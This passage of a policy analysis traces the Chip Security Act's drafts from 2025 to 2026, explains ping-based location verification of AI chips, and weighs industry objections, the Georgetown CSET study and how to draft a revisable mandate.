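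The first bill went further on later requirements. It would have required Commerce to study more mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify workloads and to change how illegally acquired chips function. Commerce would then have had two years to require any it judged appropriate.

A draft from July 2025, U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the first deadline to a year. It also listed acceptable methods:

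- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- certification by an American company that keeps secure control of the chips
- location checks using a trusted server
- any other mechanism that Commerce decides can establish location "with significant confidence"

The draft added that nothing in the act directed Commerce to require a kill switch or a hardware-based location check. An August version, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), removed workload verification and changes to smuggled chips from the subjects Commerce had to study.

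The August draft also improved the review process. All the 2025 versions ordered yearly reviews of new mechanisms, beginning two years after enactment. Under the first bill, reviewers would have considered whether to replace the later, secondary mechanisms, but not the original location check. The August draft let them consider replacing the original mechanism too, which is better because officials would have chosen that mechanism with the least experience.

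On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute text by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Clauses quoted by Rehman show that it replaced the specific requirement for location verification with a requirement that chips have a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". This is closer to a performance standard, although the clause does not define "reliable".

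Rehman objects that the substitute's list of methods calls only for "periodic" inspections, so owners might know when to expect them and could move chips beforehand. Commerce could address this by setting a detection rate too high for predictable visits to meet.

In June 2026, Congressman Bill Huizenga, the bill's main House sponsor, offered a revised text as an amendment to the House defence bill. The table compares the main versions.

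| | May 2025 bill | August 2025 draft | March 2026 substitute | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What the mechanism must do | Verify location | Permit location verification | Reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a prohibited destination | The same as in March |
| First study of improvements due | After one year | After two years | After two years | After two years |
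| Must Commerce adopt the improvements? | Yes, if it finds them appropriate | Yes, if it identifies any | No, but it may | No, but it may |

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Chinese government had already protested against the plan to include three bills on chip exports, calling the bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

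On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the plan needed and that leaders might release the text within days. The final wording could differ from every version in the table.

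### How easily officials could revise it

The June text, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), leaves most technical choices to Commerce. The department would have 210 days from enactment to report on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose a rule and a year to issue the final one. If Commerce published the proposal on its deadline and allowed 60 days for comments, officials would have only five weeks to read them and revise the rule.

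Commerce could learn which methods work best by requiring different ones in different regions and from different companies, but only if it planned the comparison. If officials used location pings where smuggling was common and inspections where it was rare, pings might appear to fail because of where they were used. Assigning the two methods at random among similar sites in the same region would be better.

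The amendment also orders four assessments, at two, three, four and five years after enactment, each estimating what it would cost to defeat the mechanisms on a large scale. This is a good way to keep the threat model up to date, since an attack that once needed a laboratory may later need only a cheap tool. But Commerce would not have to act on the findings, and the assessments would stop after the fifth year. The requirement itself would continue, because the amendment's operative clauses contain no sunset date.

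The requirement to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment may also cause a problem. It protects companies from having to install something nobody has invented, but a strict reading would tie the first requirement to the technology of 2026. Commerce might then have to use its separate power over later enhancements to adopt anything newer. Drafters could avoid this by referring to techniques that are feasible when Commerce issues or revises the rule.

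The amendment also says that it does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to hardware. This is clearer than the 2025 drafts, which referred to "hardware-based" checks. A location ping relies on a key stored in the hardware, so someone could have argued that it was hardware-based even if a manufacturer could add it through software. The new wording makes lock-in to a new circuit less likely, but companies may still build one voluntarily if it helps them win export approval.

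### How a ping-based check works

A ping-based check uses the delay in a chip's signed reply to calculate the greatest distance the chip could be from a server at a known location. The server sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, so the chip's owner can't replay an old reply. A second server compares the calculated distance with the chip's intended location and alerts someone if they don't match. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the method uses a cryptographic feature that modern AI chips already have. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia demonstrated such a check privately before releasing it. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's optional monitoring tool.

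If *t* is the round-trip time after subtracting the time the chip needs to sign, and *v* is the signal's speed (300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fibre), then:

greatest distance = *v* × *t* ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur checks chips that are supposed to be in the same city. The nearest part of China's Hainan island is roughly 1,900 kilometres away. If a chip replies within 12 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,800 kilometres from the server, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. The reply time therefore shows that the chip isn't in China without revealing its exact location.

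Network traffic and indirect cables make a chip look farther away than it is. An owner can add delay but can't make a signal travel faster than light, so a relay in Kuala Lumpur that forwards messages to a chip in China won't pass the test. To pass, the owner would have to extract the chip's key and use it in a device near the server.

Slow replies are harder to interpret. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds may come from a chip in China or from one in Kuala Lumpur with a poor connection. A chip that doesn't reply may be stolen, broken or switched off. The check can therefore clear many chips, but someone has to investigate the rest.

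Locating a chip by ping becomes less reliable near a border. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, says a ping can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in 0.8 milliseconds, so small errors in the assumed signing time matter. If the server subtracts 5 milliseconds for signing but a smuggler makes the chip sign in 1, the chip can be 400 kilometres farther away than the server calculates.

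The server could subtract only 1 millisecond from every reply time, but then a lawful chip that took 5 milliseconds to reply would seem 400 kilometres too far away. Officials have to choose between missing some smuggled chips and investigating some lawful ones. The right setting will change as chips and networks become faster, so it should be in the server's software rather than in a statute.

### The dispute over testing

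When trade associations asked for a NIST review in July 2025, their main objection was that nobody had tested the act's requirements at global scale or against adversaries. They also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, so a ping could not reach their chips.

On 3 March 2026, three weeks before the committee approved its substitute, the Semiconductor Industry Association repeated the main objection, saying it could not support "blanket mandates" for untested on-chip mechanisms. The objection fits the substitute less well, since Commerce could accept inspections that involve no on-chip mechanism. But if Commerce later required pings everywhere, the objection would apply again.

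The CAIS Action Fund calls the demand for proof before deployment a "Catch-22". It replies that facilities without an internet connection could use audits or certifications. It also rejects comparisons with the Clipper chip, arguing that a ping needs no new hardware, can't read what a chip is computing and would be controlled by companies.

These differences are real, but the fund overstates two of the act's protections. It says the act explicitly forbids kill switches. But the clause in Huizenga's June amendment provides only that nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require them. Read literally, it would not stop Commerce from requiring kill switches under some other power, and a separate clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers. If Congress wants a ban, it should write that Commerce may not require kill switches.

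The fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless they found evidence of a problem. But even the first version, as reproduced by AGORA, would have let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user. Rehman wants this record to be compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty. That may be a good idea, but an owner who accepts a check on smuggling has not necessarily agreed to a treaty register. Congress could let officials use the record for export enforcement now and require a further vote before anyone uses it for another purpose.

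Congressman Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill and a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, has argued that the technology is feasible. He told Reuters before the bill's introduction that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

Foster gave his account of Nvidia's private assurance in a November 2026 interview with MIT Technology Review, which Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarises. He recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting with "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm the account.

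Foster's account is plausible because it is consistent with the views of outside experts and with Nvidia's decision to build a location tool. But it comes from one supporter of the bill and concerns only what Nvidia can build. It is little help in estimating how often a determined smuggler would succeed, which is the stronger part of the industry's objection. A laboratory review by NIST could find technical flaws, but it would not test a method against brokers, shell companies and uncooperative data centres. We therefore need some deployment to learn how often smugglers would succeed, preferably without committing to one method first.

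### What the Georgetown study recommends

In September 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It compares ways of checking a chip's location on four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. These criteria can conflict. For example, an inspector standing beside a server knows exactly where it is but can't repeat the visit every day at thousands of sites.

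CSET favours a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It finds pings more robust than other electronic location methods, inventory software, and video or mail inspections. Combining pings with physical inspections makes sense because pings can cover many chips but don't show why one has stopped replying. Inspectors can find out why, and can use the pings to choose which sites to visit.

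CSET concludes that location verification is possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Pings are more cost-effective than inspections, and become more so as the number of chips grows. Suppose the servers used for pings cost $5 million a year however many sites they cover, and each inspection costs $10,000. Monthly inspections would cost $4.8 million a year for 40 sites, slightly less than the servers, but $48 million for 400 sites. Inspecting only the most suspicious 5 per cent of those 400 sites each month would add $2.4 million a year to the cost of the servers.

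These prices are illustrative, but the $5 million is within the range that Avellar and Grunewald estimated. Neither figure includes the cost to companies of keeping accurate records or explaining false alarms.

CSET is more cautious than the CAIS Action Fund about the benefits of location checks. It expects them to generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Officials should therefore not use location checks as a reason to approve sales to high-risk buyers they would otherwise refuse. Those sales could increase smuggling overall, even if the checks caught many smugglers.

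The study's main advice on drafting is to start with a flexible rule that lets each responsible company choose its own method during a testing period. The Bureau of Industry and Security could then require the best method or methods, or keep the flexible rule. This largely avoids the Catch-22, because companies would produce evidence from real use before the government decided whether to standardise.

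Officials will learn little from the testing period if every company chooses the cheapest method and reports success in its own way. To make the results comparable, they should decide before testing begins what each company must report, such as the share of chips that failed a check, how many failures had a harmless cause, and how long each investigation took. They should also stage some mock diversions, because if a method never raises an alarm, it may be missing diversions or there may have been none to detect.

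CSET would leave less choice about who is responsible. A chip may pass from its designer to a server maker, a distributor and a cloud company, each of which knows only part of its history. CSET therefore wants one entity to know each chip's intended location and verify it, even after the chip changes hands. That entity could be the Bureau, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

It recommends that a third party certified by the Bureau run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Chip designers profit from sales to smugglers as well as lawful buyers, so using an independent operator is reasonable. But a company that earned its income from the servers would have its own reason to oppose a replacement. A fixed-term contract and a published specification for the servers' messages would let the government change operators without changing the chips.

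### The costs of a rule that can change

A rule that is easy to revise makes it harder for companies to plan. Suppose a company can develop a location check for $30 million and expects to earn $8 million a year from it. If the company is sure the rule will last five years, it can expect to earn $40 million and should invest. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the government will drop the method after two years, the expected income is only $28 million (16 + 0.5 × 24), and the company should not invest.

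The government could promise to accept an approved method for at least three years. Expected income would then be $32 million (24 + 0.5 × 16), so the investment would be worthwhile again. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator also lasts three years. The promise should have an exception for serious security flaws, because otherwise smugglers could keep exploiting a flaw until the promise expired.

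Companies may also invest too little in quality. If a performance standard requires a 95 per cent detection rate, a company has no reason to pay for 99 per cent unless it gets something in return. The 2025 drafts suggested faster export licensing for products with improved mechanisms. That would encourage investment, but the reward could itself cause lock-in unless Commerce kept it open to every method that achieved the same result.

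Allowing several methods creates a different problem. Suppose five methods each produce records in their own format. A chip's new owner may use a different method from the previous owner, and each of the 20 possible switches from one method to another (5 × 4) could require its own conversion software. If all five methods used a common format for the chip's identity, the time and the result, each would need only one converter.

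A common format is worth fixing early for this reason, but it would also be the hardest part to replace once several governments used it. It should require only what every method needs, and have a version number and room for new fields. The ping's round-trip time, for example, should be an optional field, because an inspector would have nothing to put in it.

Revisions can also weaken a rule. Between May 2025 and June 2026, most changes to the Chip Security Act gave companies more time or Commerce more discretion. The March version required the final rule to include a duty to report failed checks, but the June version says only that the rule "may" include one. Rehman suspects that industry pressure caused the longer deadlines. Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill had benefited from industry feedback.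 Some of these changes were improvements, so the trend toward leniency doesn't by itself prove that the industry captured the process. Requiring officials to publish the evidence for each change would make it easier to judge whether it did.

The June amendment includes a waiver that would let Commerce suspend the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security, and if its existing powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice, compared with seven days in the August 2025 draft. The longer notice would slow an urgent waiver but would give Congress some time to object.

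Foreign buyers have to consider how the law might change. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced AI chips. The current act doesn't order kill switches, but that may not reassure buyers much if one of its cosponsors wants to control who can run the same chips. Congress can't rule out future laws, but it can require a new vote for any new purpose and limit the present mandate to functions that would be of little use for switching chips off.

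### Questions for judging a draft mandate

A rule doesn't need every safeguard described above. A short trial may not need a sunset clause, and a company that has to redesign a chip needs more certainty than one that only has to update a server. The following questions should help drafters find most of the wording that would be hard to revise.

1. **Does the draft require a result or a method?** If it names a method, the drafters should explain why no other could achieve the same result.
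2. **Can anyone measure the result?** Words such as "reliable" need a detection rate, a time limit and a test, although an agency can set these later.
3. **Who can change each technical detail?** The legislature should decide the purpose and the limits on the agency's power. Timing thresholds, message formats and lists of approved methods belong in rules or guidance.
4. **What happens after a bad review?** The agency should have to correct the rule by a set date or publish its reasons for keeping it.
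5. **Do the reviews last as long as the rule?** If they stop first, the rule should expire or come up for renewal at the same time.
6. **What happens to chips that companies have already sold?** The Chip Security Act would apply when a company exported, re-exported or transferred a chip abroad, so a chip that stayed with its foreign owner could escape the requirement. A revised rule should also say how long older chips may use the old method.
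7. **Can a new supplier or operator take over?** The government should have the right to use the necessary records and message formats, and no company should be able to veto a replacement.
8. **Can officials use the feature for something else?** If so, the draft should say who has to approve the new use and whether the chips' owners will be consulted.
9. **How much notice will companies get?** They need a guaranteed period in which to recover their investment, with a faster process for serious security flaws.
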